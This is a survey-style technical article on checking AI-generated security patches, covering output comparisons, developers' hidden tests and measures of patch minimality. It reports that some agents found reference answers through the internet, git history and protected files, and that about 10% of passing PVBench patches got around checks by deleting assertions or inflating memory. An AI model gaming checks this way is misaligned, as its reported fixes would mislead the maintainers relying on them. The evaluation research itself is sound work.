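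The functional checks cannot replace the security tests. RoboDuck, another AIxCC system, passed all three functional checks on 51.6% of tasks but stopped the supplied PoC on only 46.5%. So on some tasks, the patched program behaved properly on ordinary inputs but was still open to the reported attack.

The output comparison takes the most work to set up of the three checks, but it catches patches that the rest of the verifier misses. When Shen and colleagues removed it, the share of tasks counted as solved rose by 8.1 points on average, and by between 4.7 and 11.3 points for individual agents. They also read the 18 Codex patches that had failed only this check. All 18 were wrong. In 15 cases the agent had not found the real fault, and in 3 it had added a condition so broad that the program refused valid inputs. This is good evidence that the check rarely rejects correct patches from Codex,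 though the team did not report the same review for the other ten agents.

### Comparing the program's internal state

Meta had built a similar comparison into AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 C and C++ vulnerabilities released in 2025. Its verifier first fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes. It then compares variables inside the running program with those in the reference-patched version, whereas PatchBench compares the final output.

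The agent and the developers may have changed different functions, so the verifier needs a point where it can compare the two programs. It records the chain of function calls that leads to each change and finds where the chains meet. After the patched function has returned, a debugger reads the arguments, return values and local variables of a function just above that point. As in PatchBench, the verifier runs each input three times to identify values that vary by chance. It also ignores any field with "build" or "time" in its name. If both programs time out, it treats their behaviour as the same.

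The comparison rejected most patches. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the repair tool produced a patch that compiled and stopped the PoC for 61.1% of the vulnerabilities in an easier subset, but it produced one that also passed fuzzing and the comparison for only 5.3% of them. These figures alone do not show whether the patches were bad or the verifier was too strict.

Comparing variables may be too strict a test, because two programs can give users identical results while holding different values along the way. One correct patch for the file server might store the checked path as a string, and another as a path object. Users would receive the same file, but a comparison of variables could show a difference. Shen and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both make this objection to AutoPatchBench.

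In Meta's own check, security experts reviewed 44 patches from Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing, and judged 5 correct and 39 wrong. The comparison passed all 5 correct patches. This is weak evidence that it rarely rejects correct patches, because a verifier that wrongly rejected a third of them would still pass five in a row about one time in eight.

The same review shows the opposite error, accepting wrong patches, more clearly. The comparison caught 32 of the 39 wrong patches, but the other 7 were among the 12 patches it accepted. Comparing more of the program's state does not help when the inputs never reach the difference. For a number of vulnerabilities, the PoC never reached the debugger's breakpoint in the reference-patched program, so the verifier had no states to compare.

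### Using the vulnerable program as the specification

Both benchmarks depend on a reference patch, which doesn't exist when an agent repairs a newly discovered vulnerability. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses the vulnerable program instead. A vulnerable program usually handles most inputs correctly, so *DEEPDIFF* treats the program's behaviour as correct on every input that doesn't crash it.

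Their rule compares the vulnerable program V with the patched program P. An input x is a witness against the patch if V runs on x without crashing and Obs(V, x) ≠ Obs(P, x), where Obs(V, x) is the observed behaviour of V on x. A single witness proves that the patch changed the program's behaviour on an input that did not crash the original. As with blocked attacks, failing to find a witness proves much less.

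DeepDiff's rule can catch an incorrect patch to opensc, a set of tools for smart cards, that passed the project's tests. The vulnerable program converts a name to a number and uses it as a position in an array without checking that it is within bounds. The developers added the missing check. The incorrect patch also added a check but reversed an earlier condition, so the function stopped whenever the conversion succeeded. As a result, the patched program rejected every valid name along with the attack. Under DeepDiff's rule, any valid name is a witness, because the vulnerable program creates a file for it and the patched program does not.

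DeepDiff adds code to the function affected by the vulnerability or the patch to record each value the function writes to a variable. It then compares the records from the two programs, ignoring memory addresses and the order of the writes. This is closer to AutoPatchBench's comparison than to PatchBench's, and it has the same weakness. A harmless change, such as renaming a variable, can look like a change in behaviour.

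Sarker and Lahiri tested the method on 118 vulnerabilities from CyberGym-E2E. They made wrong patches by altering the developers' fixes in one to three places, for instance by negating a condition or shifting a limit by one. After removing patches that failed to stop the PoC, they had 251 wrong patches and 134 correct ones. The correct patches were the developers' fixes and equivalent versions of them.

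Running the patched programs on benign inputs and checking only for crashes and build failures exposed 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing behaviour on the same inputs exposed 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. The first check did not run the projects' own tests, so the 6% doesn't measure how well regression suites work.

The results depended heavily on where the inputs came from. For most of the methods below, Claude Opus 4.6 helped to write them.

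| Method | Wrong patches flagged | Correct patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the PoC until it no longer crashes the program | 10% | 6% |
| Model writes inputs from the crash report and the code | 46% | 16% |
| Model predicts how this patch changes behaviour, then an agent writes inputs to show it | 64% | 18% |
| As above, but every patch is tested on the inputs written for all patches | 71% | 30% |
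| Model's prediction alone, without running anything | 79% | 19% |

The model did best when nobody ran its predictions, but this may be due more to the kind of wrong patches it was given than to the method. A reversed condition in an otherwise sensible fix is easy to spot by reading, while an agent's genuine attempt at a fix may look quite reasonable even if it misunderstands the bug. When the researchers ran the predicted inputs, 65% of those that did not harm the vulnerable program produced a difference in behaviour.

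The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how many patches are wrong. Almost two thirds were wrong in this experiment. If only 20 in every 100 were wrong, the same rates would flag about 13 wrong patches and 14 correct ones. Counting only alarms for which the model had described a visible change in behaviour cut the share of correct patches flagged from 18% to 13%, while the share of wrong patches caught fell only from 64% to 62%.

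### When the old behaviour was wrong

PatchBench and DeepDiff use different programs as the standard for correct behaviour. Shen and colleagues chose the reference-patched program because a fix may need to change results on inputs that never crashed. In the mruby case, for example, the faulty compiler could also produce silent errors, and a verifier that used the vulnerable program as its standard would count those as correct.

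Sarker and Lahiri found such cases in their own data. In another opensc bug, a function requested data from a smart card and received a return code. If the code was zero, the function freed a record and then used it, which was the vulnerability. If the code was negative, meaning an error, the function carried on anyway. The developers corrected the condition so that the function now frees the record and stops when there is an error. DeepDiff flags this fix because the program used to continue after an error without crashing. It would not flag a narrower patch that removed only the faulty free, even though the function would still ignore errors.

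But a reference patch can also be too strict a standard. In a third opensc bug, a loop subtracted the length of each entry from the number of bytes left. When the two were equal, the result fell below zero and wrapped around to a huge number. The developers fixed this by changing `>` to `>=` in one comparison, but they also added a limit on the reading position, which changed the program's behaviour on some inputs that had never crashed it. An agent that changed only the comparison could therefore fail an output check against the developers' version. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by manually stripping unrelated changes from their reference patches, but it is not obvious that an extra limit in the same loop counts as unrelated.

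The DeepDiff experiment gives a rough idea of how often the old behaviour is the wrong standard for judging a patch. Sarker and Lahiri attribute 29% of their false alarms to flaws in the analysis, such as its trouble with renamed variables. If the rest reflect real changes in behaviour, and the same share holds for the method with an 18% false-alarm rate, about one correct patch in eight changed what the program did on an input that had not crashed it. That is too many to justify automatically rejecting every patch that raises an alarm. Sarker and Lahiri instead use an alarm to prompt a developer to review the patch, and supply the input that exposed the difference.

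Their experiment provides less evidence about wrong patches that preserve wrong behaviour, because its wrong patches were altered copies of good fixes. PatchBench's results suggest that agents do write such patches. In 15 of the 18 Codex patches that only the output check caught, the agent missed the real fault and either left the program's faulty results in place or changed good ones. A comparison with the vulnerable program would pass any patch that left the faulty results unchanged. The reference-patched program is therefore the better standard for a benchmark with carefully checked reference patches. Shen and colleagues suggest the vulnerable program as a fallback for real deployments, where no reference exists, and acknowledge that it is weaker.

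For flaws that never crash a program, the fallback needs more than a sanitizer. The original file server sends `/etc/passwd` without any error, so a rule based on crashes would count that as correct behaviour and flag patch D for refusing the request. Planting a marked file outside the shared folder helps only partly, because the verifier could classify requests that return the marker as attacks but would still treat requests for any other outside file as normal use. To judge D fairly, someone has to specify which files the server is supposed to share.

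## Hidden tests written by the project's own developers

When maintainers fix a vulnerability, they often add a test in the same commit that specifies how the repaired program should behave. A benchmark can hide this test from the agent and use it to score the agent's patch. Vul4Py takes its exploit tests from such commits. Other researchers use developers' tests to check more broadly whether a patch does what the maintainers intended.

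### From the fix commit to a hidden test

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 past security bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 projects. A fix commit usually changes both the program and its tests, so they used the maintainers' fix as the reference patch and put the test changes in a separate file called `test.diff`, which the verifier can apply to the vulnerable source code. They left out any bug whose fix commit added no meaningful test.

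The agent works on a copy of the vulnerable source. It has no internet access, sees a git history with only one commit, and runs as a user that cannot read the reference patch or `test.diff`. When Le and colleagues removed these barriers, agents found the answer through the internet, the git history and the protected files.

Once the agent has finished, the verifier goes through four phases.

1. **Build.** It compiles the project with the agent's patch.
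2. **PoC.** It runs each PoC ten times, and a single crash from the vulnerability fails the patch. The repetition helps with bugs that crash the program only occasionally, such as race conditions.
3. **Regression suite.** It runs the tests the project had before the fix.
4. **Developer's test.** It restores the test files that the maintainers changed, in case the agent has edited them, then applies `test.diff` and runs the suite again.

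A patch fully resolves a bug only if it passes all four phases. The reference patch also had to pass them before the bug could enter the dataset.

### Two patches for one PHP crash

PHP's `range()` function returns a list of values between two arguments. Issue GH-13094 reported that `range(9.9, '0')` crashed the PHP interpreter. PHP allows a call to mix a number with a string that contains a digit, and this one should have counted down from 9.9.

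The function gives each argument a type code, and a code of 6 or more means a string. If at least one argument is a string, the function returns either a list of characters, as in `range('a', 'e')`, or a list of numbers. The faulty code decided which by adding the two type codes. If the sum was below 12, it produced numbers. Otherwise it treated both arguments as strings.

This is safe only if two strings are the only arguments whose codes add up to 12. In the crashing call, the codes were 5 and 7, which also add up to 12, so PHP read the number 9.9 as a string and crashed.

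*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two patches for this bug. The maintainers replaced the sum with a direct check of each code, so that any mixed pair goes to the numeric branch. An automated repair tool kept the sum and added a check just before the function reads the strings, which makes PHP stop with a `ValueError` if either argument is not a string.

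Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. The developer's test makes the same call as the PoC and also compares the result with the correct list of ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. The maintainers' patch passes because it returns that list, while the tool's patch returns an error and fails.

PHP's rules support the maintainers' position. *Define proper semantics for range() function*, a proposal adopted for PHP 8.3, made `range()` raise errors for incompatible types, but a number paired with a string still produces numbers, sometimes with a warning. The tool's patch therefore broke a feature that PHP's developers had deliberately kept.

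The output comparisons in PatchBench and DeepDiff would probably have missed this, because both leave out inputs that crash the vulnerable program. The tool's check only affects calls that would otherwise read a number as a string, and those calls crashed the vulnerable program. A developer's test can cover these inputs because it includes the correct result for them.

### PVBench

Yu and colleagues built PVBench from 209 vulnerabilities in 20 widely used C and C++ projects. They call the developers' tests PoC+ because maintainers usually make them by adding an expected result to the proof of concept (PoC). The tests take three forms.

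| What the test checks | Example | What a patch must do to pass |
|---|---|---|
| The program's output | Exiv2, a tool for image metadata | Return exit code 253 and print the expected text |
| Results along the way | HDF5, a data storage library | Make the call that used to crash return the library's failure code |
| Assertions inside a script | CPython, the standard Python interpreter | Raise a `TypeError` for `sys.remote_exec(0, None)` |

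They ran three repair tools, each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and gave every combination five attempts at each vulnerability. The verifier first ran the PoC and the regression suite, which are the usual checks. Patches that passed both were then tested with the developer's test.

| Tool and model | Passes the usual checks | Passes the developer's test too | Share of passing patches that then fail |
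|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent + Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent + GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
| San2Patch + Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 49.8% |
| San2Patch + GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% |
| SWE-agent + Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| SWE-agent + GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 41.3% |

Of the 2,952 patches that passed the usual checks, 1,250 (42%) failed the developer's test. The extra test also changes how the tools compare. With Claude Sonnet 4, San2Patch beats SWE-agent by 12 points on the usual checks but by only 1 point when the developer's test is included.

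The failures cluster by vulnerability. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, at least one patch passed the usual checks but none of the 30 attempts passed the developer's test. For another 31%, every patch that passed the usual checks also passed the developer's test. Yu and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the vulnerability and less on the tool. Some bugs may be hard to understand, but the same pattern would appear if some tests required a result that no tool could have guessed.

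### Newer models and better-informed agents

The models in PVBench date from 2025. Le and colleagues tested a newer one, Claude Opus 4.7, alongside two older Claude models. All three ran in OpenCode, an open-source agent harness, and received build and test instructions but no PoC.

| Model | Stops the PoC | Passes the regression suite | Passes the developer's test | PoC-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
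|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

The models score nearly the same on the regression suite, and stopping the PoC is becoming too easy. Even with Opus 4.7, about a third of the patches that stop the PoC fail the developer's test.

In Le and colleagues' results, the developer's-test rate rose by 16.9 points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, while the PoC rate rose by 12.5. These figures don't support their claim that the developer's-test rate improves much more slowly than the PoC rate, or their abstract's description of its improvement as marginal. Only the step from Sonnet 4.0 to 4.5 fits their description. Each model ran once per bug, so small differences may be chance, and part of the later gain could come from Opus 4.7 recalling published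 fixes.

The share of failures for Sonnet 4.0, 44%, is close to the 42% in PVBench. This is limited corroboration, because the two studies have two researchers in common and all ten C and C++ projects in the newer dataset also appear in PVBench.

Le and colleagues ran two further experiments with Sonnet 4.0, giving the agent more information in each. One added the scripts that the verifier uses to build and test the project. The other kept those scripts and added the PoC. Each cell shows the pass rate without the added information, then with it.

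| Extra information | Bugs | Stops the PoC | Passes the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build and test instructions | C/C++ | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
| Build and test instructions | Go | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| Build and test instructions | Rust | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |
| PoC as readable source code | Go | 69.4% → 95.2% | 41.9% → 48.4% |
| PoC as a binary or text file | C/C++ | 92.0% → 92.0% | 36.0% → 36.0% |

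Build instructions helped most in C and C++, where projects use many different build systems. An agent that can't compile the program can't test its own edits. Go and Rust projects mostly build with one standard command, so the agents needed less help. The rise in the C and C++ pass rate on the developer's test amounts to two more passing fixes out of 25.

The Go PoCs were short programs that showed which function to call and with what arguments. Given these, the agent stopped the PoC on 16 more of the 62 bugs but passed the developer's test on only 4 more, so most of the gain was in blocking the one attack it had been shown. The C and C++ PoCs made no difference, probably because they were hard to read and the bug report already included a sanitizer trace pointing to the crash.

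Two benchmarks with the same bugs could therefore report PoC rates 20 points or more apart, depending on what the agent is told. In these experiments, the rate on the developers' tests changed by at most 8 points.

### When a secure patch fails the test

A developer's test may check a detail unrelated to security, such as the exact text Exiv2 must print. A patch that safely rejected the malicious file but printed a different message would fail that test.

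Maintainers may not have made the choice deliberately. Yu and colleagues found that five of the projects, including PHP and the LLVM compiler project, have scripts that help generate expected results from a program's actual output. Those five projects account for 97 of the 209 vulnerabilities. Maintainers can review what a script records, but a test that requires an exact match may still check details that nobody meant to require.

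An agent could infer other choices. Python programs conventionally raise a `TypeError` for an argument of the wrong type, and PHP's rules for `range()` are public. CWE-bench requires that an agent be able to infer every graded behaviour. This requirement would probably allow both of those tests, but it would exclude a test that depends on the wording of a new error message.

Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by including a vulnerability only if its fix left the program's features unchanged, so that no test requires a feature the vulnerable version never had. This rule does not cover error types or messages.

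They also compared all 1,702 patches that passed the developers' tests with the maintainers' fixes, judged 74% to be semantically equivalent, and present this as evidence that the tests are reliable. But reviewing passing patches can only reveal false accepts. The objection is about false rejects, which would be among the 1,250 patches that failed.

Of the passing patches, 264 (16%) worked correctly but were slower than the maintainers' fix or less clearly correct. This is some indirect evidence that developers' tests don't always force an agent to copy the maintainers' approach.

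Yu and colleagues examined the failing patches too, and sorted them into three groups.

| Reason given for the failure | Patches | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Specification violation | 680 | The patch is in the right place but breaks a specification or documented requirement |
| Incorrect root cause | 515 | The patch changes a different function from the maintainers' fix |
| Poor code practice | 55 | The patch is in the right place and follows the specification, but the code is badly written |

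None of these groups covers correct patches that the test wrongly rejected, so the review could not measure how often that happens. The PHP patch belongs to the largest group, where the case for calling a patch wrong is fairly strong. If the reviewers were right about all 680, 23% of the patches that passed the usual checks broke behaviour the project had promised.

The 515 patches are harder to judge, since a fix in a different function can still be valid. In one CPython bug, the interpreter crashed when a script deleted `_fields`, a list of names that Python's documentation says every syntax-tree class has, and then created a syntax-tree object. The maintainers made the list mandatory when Python creates the object. A repair tool instead added a check for a missing value in the general-purpose function where the crash occurred, so the function now reports an error. The documentation favours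 the maintainers' version, since the tool's patch still treats the list as optional. But both patches stop the crash, and Yu and colleagues do not show an attack that gets past the tool's version.

Even poor coding practice can be a security problem. In a bug from LLVM, a tool checked for integer overflow by adding two numbers and testing whether the result had grown. C++ does not define what happens when signed integers overflow, so a compiler may assume that they never do and remove the check, which would leave the program unprotected.

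About half of the gap in PVBench seems to come from patches that are incorrect by a standard other than the maintainers' preferences. The rest mixes wrong patches with possible disagreements, in unknown proportions. All 18 Codex patches that failed only PatchBench's output check were wrong, which suggests that wrong patches may also be common in the rest of the PVBench gap.

Le and colleagues answer the objection mainly by limiting what they claim. They took the tests from the maintainers' commits to avoid setting the standard of correctness themselves, and they acknowledge that some tests may be incomplete or too narrow. They treat a pass as evidence that a patch is closer to what the maintainers intended, and recommend that benchmarks report it alongside the PoC rate. They do not sort the 33 Opus 4.7 failures into faulty repairs and acceptable alternatives, so their experiment doesn't show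 how many there are of each.

Another option is to rewrite the tests. Wei and colleagues adapted some of PatchEval's security tests from the projects' regression tests. A revised version, *PatchEval-Verified*, aims to accept any valid repair, even if it doesn't follow the official patch or a particular strategy. This should reduce false rejects, but someone has to decide which differences are acceptable for each vulnerability.

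### Wrong and clumsy patches that pass

Yu and colleagues describe the share of patches that pass the developers' tests as an upper bound on the rate of correct repair, which assumes that the tests never reject a correct patch. Le and colleagues call it a lower bound, which assumes that the tests never accept a wrong one. Neither assumption is safe, so the rate is better read as an estimate that could be too high or too low.

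False accepts do occur. In PVBench, the reviewers judged that 172 of the 1,702 passing patches, about 10%, got around a check without fixing the fault. Some allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that an out-of-bounds access no longer caused a crash. Others deleted a failing assertion (a check that stops the program when something is wrong) or changed a variable just before the assertion ran.

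A developer's test can also repeat a mistake in the fix it was written with, as a test written alongside the incomplete 2016 plexus-utils fix might have done.

A correct patch can pass the tests whether it is neat or clumsy. In another PHP bug, the interpreter read past the end of an array because it looked up virtual properties, which have no entry there. The maintainers added one condition to skip those properties. A repair tool put bounds checks around two array accesses, which stopped the bad read but did not make its cause clear. Both patches passed the developer's test, and the reviewers noticed the difference only by reading the code.

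## How patch minimality is measured

Patches D and E make the same repair to the file server, but E also includes a correct rewrite of the whole module. The tests described so far can't distinguish between them. To prefer D, a verifier has to measure how much each patch changes and how much of that change the fix required. Most work on such measures comes from research on ordinary bugs.

### Why maintainers want small patches

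Someone usually reads a patch before a project accepts it. A reviewer of patch E has to work out which lines fix the vulnerability, whether the others change what the server does, and whether the rewrite introduces a new vulnerability. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) point out in *When Models Edit Too Much* that a needlessly large patch takes more effort to review and can hide regressions that the tests do not cover. They use the term "over-editing" for fixing a bug while changing more code than necessary.

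Small patches are also easier to backport (copy into older versions of the software that people still use). The more code a patch touches, the more likely it is that the older version differs there and someone has to adapt the patch by hand.

The Linux kernel limits the size of fixes to its stable releases. According to the kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*, a patch "cannot be bigger than 100 lines, with context", and must be obviously correct and tested. An older version of the documentation also required each patch to fix only one thing.

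The context is the unchanged code that a diff prints around each change, usually three lines on either side. Five one-line changes scattered through a file use about 40 lines of the allowance, because each needs a deleted line, an added line and six lines of context. Five changes to adjacent lines use only 16, because they share the same six lines of context. So the limit also discourages scattered edits, which are harder to review.

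Most security fixes should fit within such a limit. *Investigating Vulnerability-Fixing Commits* (Almeida and Andrade, 2025) found that vulnerability fixes typically change few files and lines. But a fixed limit can't show that a patch is minimal, since a 90-line patch passes even if five lines would have been enough.

### What each measure costs and misses

| Measure | What it costs | What it misses |
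|---|---|---|
| Number of changed lines and files | Almost nothing | Whether the fix needed a long patch |
| Limit on which files may change | Someone has to choose the files for each task | Rewrites inside a permitted file, and correct fixes outside the list |
| Edit distance from the original code | Little computing time | How large the fix had to be |
| Size relative to a reference patch | Someone has to prepare and check the reference patch | Whether a larger patch is a valid alternative fix |
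| Added complexity | A program that can parse the language | Rewrites that add no branches or nesting |
| Necessity of each change | Many extra builds and test runs | Surplus changes that depend on one another, and needed changes that no test covers |

Limiting the files an agent can edit helps keep it away from the tests and build scripts, but it is a poor measure of patch size. In the mruby case, a list of permitted files drawn from the crash stack would have excluded the compiler, where the fault was.

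Patch size is informative only if the patch works. An agent that changes nothing has an edit distance of zero. Patch B replaces only one line but refuses every download, while patch D replaces two lines and adds a five-line function. Zhu and colleagues therefore calculate edit size only for repairs that pass the tests.

### Excess edit distance

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The result depends on the unit being edited. *PAFT* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Java bug in which a loop stopped at the first unsuitable option when it should have skipped to the next one. The fix replaces `break` with `continue`. This is eight edits if the unit is a character, but one if the unit is a token, meaning a single keyword, name, operator or punctuation mark. A diff shows it as two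 changed lines, one deleted and one added.

Zhu and colleagues count tokens, so that a long variable name weighs no more than a short one. They first remove comments and differences in formatting. They then divide the number of edits by the length of the longer version:

d(X, Y) = token edits between X and Y ÷ tokens in the longer of X and Y

Let C be the faulty code, G the code with the known minimal fix, and M the code with the model's fix. The excess edit distance is the model's distance from the faulty code minus the distance of the known fix:

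E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Suppose the faulty function has 50 tokens and the known fix replaces one of them, so d(G, C) = 1/50 = 0.02. The model returns an 80-token function that is 35 edits away from the faulty one, so d(M, C) = 35/80 = 0.4375. The excess is 0.4375 − 0.02 = 0.4175.

An excess of zero means that the model changed as much as the known fix did, though possibly in different code. A negative excess means that it changed less. Zhu and colleagues trained models to make small edits, and 8.5% of the models' correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the "minimal" fix. One possible reason is that the tests exposed only some of the errors in those programs, so a model could pass without correcting the rest. The known fix is therefore a good reference point, but it is not always the smallest patch that passes.

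Dividing by length makes scores hard to compare between short and long code. If the same 35 edits turned a function of 1,000 tokens into one of 1,030, the excess would be about 0.033, although a reviewer would have as many changes to check. A verifier for large files would need a different threshold, or it could also report the number of edits.

The subtraction also requires a reference patch without unrelated changes, which maintainers' commits do not always provide.

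### How much models over-edit

Zhu and colleagues avoided unreliable reference patches by breaking working code themselves. They took 400 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming problems with tests and correct solutions. They put one or two small errors into each solution, for example by changing `<` to `<=`, shifting a list index by one or reversing a condition, and kept the task only if the tests then failed. The known fix undoes the errors. It changes a single token in half of the tasks and at most two lines in any task.

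In one task, a function had an off-by-one error in a boundary, which could be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to validate the input, convert data types, handle missing values and resample a curve. Both the one-line fix and GPT-5.4's patch passed all five tests.

The table shows five of the models, each at its high reasoning setting. Zhu and colleagues ran every model twice, once asking it only to fix the function and once also asking it to "keep as much of the original code as possible".

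| Model | Pass rate, plain request | Excess distance, plain request | Pass rate, with the clause | Excess distance, with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.07 | 93.0% | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 0.10 | 87.8% | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.30 | 83.3% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.27 | 77.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.44 | 78.5% | 0.23 |

In this selection, the models that pass most often also tend to make smaller edits, but the pass rate predicts edit size poorly. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 and Mistral Medium both passed about 80% of the tasks on the plain request, but their excess distances were 0.30 and 0.13. Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced over-editing. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models, the excess rose from 0.108 with 14 billion parameters to 0.127 with 32 billion.

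Across 50 model settings, the added clause lowered the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the pass rate by 2.3 percentage points. Stronger wording can reduce the excess further. Qwen3-14B had an average excess of 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with the standard clause and 0.024 when told to change at most three lines, while its pass rate stayed between 79% and 81%.

So a good part of the over-editing comes from how the models interpret the request. The plain prompt may have encouraged it, because it asked the model to "fix and complete" a function that was already complete apart from the errors. If a benchmark scores patch size, the agent's instructions should therefore include that fact.

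### Whether the score matches human judgment

Zhu and colleagues asked three developers, each with five to ten years of experience, to compare 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. For each pair, the developers judged which patch was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original code. When a majority had a preference, they chose the patch with the lower excess distance as easier to review in 94.8% of cases and as more faithful in 96.9%.

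This is good evidence that excess distance can rank two patches for the same small bug, but it does not show where a verifier should set the pass/fail threshold. A separate audit of 100 passing repairs with high excess distance is more useful for that. The annotator judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Excluding the unclear cases, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits.

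If a verifier failed every patch like these, about one in six of its rejections would be wrong. That estimate is rough because only one person did the audit. On this evidence, a high score justifies a closer look at a patch, but not automatic rejection.

Added complexity is another measure of minimality. It is the cognitive complexity of the model's version, a score that rises with branches and nesting, minus that of the known fix. This catches short patches that make the code harder to follow. Excluding pairs with equal complexity, it matched the developers' majority preference in 72.7% of cases for ease of review and 69.2% for faithfulness. It works better as a supplement to edit distance than as a replacement, because a model can completely rewrite a calculation without adding a branch.

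### What the extra code does

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the types of surplus edits in 530 passing repairs with an excess distance of at least 0.5. A repair could have more than one label.

| Kind of over-editing | Share of repairs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Added broad validation, checks or fallbacks |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the task again instead of making a local repair |
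| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed the function's outputs or side effects |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added extras such as plots or reports |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or hardcoded data |

Contract drift matters most to a verifier because it changes the program's behaviour without failing the tests. In one task, a function recorded processor use on separate lines. GPT-5.5 fixed the errors but also made the function collect all the measurements and write them as a single JSON array, which could break a program that read the old file line by line. A minimality check would flag this patch even though it passed the functional tests. The 34.7% share for contract drift is less certain than the others, because five models that labelled a sample of repairs agreed only moderately on this category.

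All these results come from fixing ordinary bugs, not security vulnerabilities, in Python functions. The functions average about ten lines, and each bug was inserted with a small edit. Fixing a real vulnerability can require changes in several files.

Added input validation, the most common kind of over-editing, would also be harder to judge in a security patch. It is unnecessary when a bug can be fixed by changing a `<`, but in patch D the new check on the path is the fix itself. Comparing a patch with a reference accounts for this because the reference contains the check too. A verifier that penalized all new checks would lower the scores of many correct fixes.

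### Measures that need no reference patch

PAFT is a method for training models to make smaller repairs. Yang and colleagues evaluated it with measures that compare a passing patch only with the faulty code, after removing comments and normalizing whitespace.

- **Average edit distance (AED)** is the mean number of character edits between the faulty code and the patched code.
- **Code consistency rate (CCR)** is the share of lines in the patched code that also appear, unchanged, in the faulty code, averaged over the bugs.
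- **Average total changed lines and tokens** (ATCL and ATCT) are the mean numbers of lines or tokens that the patch adds and deletes.

Without a reference patch, none of these measures can distinguish an inflated patch from one for a bug that needed a large fix, which complicates comparisons between models. On Defects4J, a benchmark of real Java bugs, DeepSeek-V3 passed the tests on 40.6% of its first attempts and had an AED of 158.3, while Qwen3-Max passed on 30.4% and had an AED of 104.3. DeepSeek-V3 may have over-edited more. But each average covers only the bugs that the model fixed, so DeepSeek-V3's higher AED could also come from fixing more of the bugs that required long patches.

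CCR also gives a score of 100% to any patch that only deletes lines, because every remaining line comes from the original. A patch that only deleted the file server's preview handler would get this score even though it removes a feature.

Yang and colleagues had three annotators compare pairs of passing patches for 50 Defects4J bugs. They then calculated how well each measure agreed with each annotator using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For randomly chosen pairs, kappa was between 0.65 and 0.87 for AED, depending on the annotator, and between 0.36 and 0.51 for changed lines. CCR agreed with the annotators about as well as AED did. On pairs chosen because a measure conflicted with at least one of the size counts, however, AED agreed with them better than CCR did.

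Because the annotators were instructed to avoid unnecessary modifications, the study helps in choosing between measures of size but provides little evidence of how much reviewers care about size.

Counting lines may still be good enough for short functions. Zhu and colleagues recalculated the excess in one of their experiments using changed lines instead of tokens, and the two measures ranked individual repairs in much the same order (correlation 0.91). They got nearly the same result by comparing syntax trees, which represent the code's structure and are less sensitive to surface differences.

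CodeBLEU, a common measure of code similarity, did worse. In two examples, o4-mini fixed the bugs with few edits but renamed some variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. CodeBLEU scored the rewrite as the smaller change because it left longer stretches of the original text intact.

The two research groups also got different results when they asked for small changes. When Yang and colleagues added "with the minimal change" to the prompt for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, its mean AED rose slightly, from 142.9 to 148.6, although the median fell from 113 to 104.5. The model also fixed more bugs with the new prompt, so the averages cover different sets of repairs, but the results still show that asking for a small patch does not guarantee one.

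### Removing changes one at a time

A score for the whole patch does not show which edits were unnecessary. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) comes closer by scoring the edits themselves. It measures edit-level precision, roughly the share of a model's edits that the repair needed, and bug-level recall, the share of bugs that the model fixed. Like Zhu and colleagues, the researchers put known bugs into correct programs, so they knew which edits a repair needed. No frontier model in the evaluation exceeded 72% precision, even when explicitly told to debug minimally. The evaluation included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

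A verifier can also check whether a patch needs all of its changes without using a reference patch. It splits the patch into separate changes, undoes one and runs all the tests again. If they still pass, the patch did not need that change, as far as the tests can show. The verifier leaves it out and continues until undoing any one of the remaining changes makes a test fail. Researchers call such a patch 1-minimal.

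Delta debugging speeds up the search by trying to remove many changes at once. It is usually used to shrink an input that makes a program fail, but it can also shrink a patch while keeping the tests passing. The procedure in lecture notes from the University of Washington, adapted for patches, has four steps.

1. Split the changes into two groups and test each group alone.
2. If one group passes by itself, discard the other and start again with the group that passed.
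3. If neither does, leave out one group at a time and test the rest. If the rest pass, discard the group that was left out.
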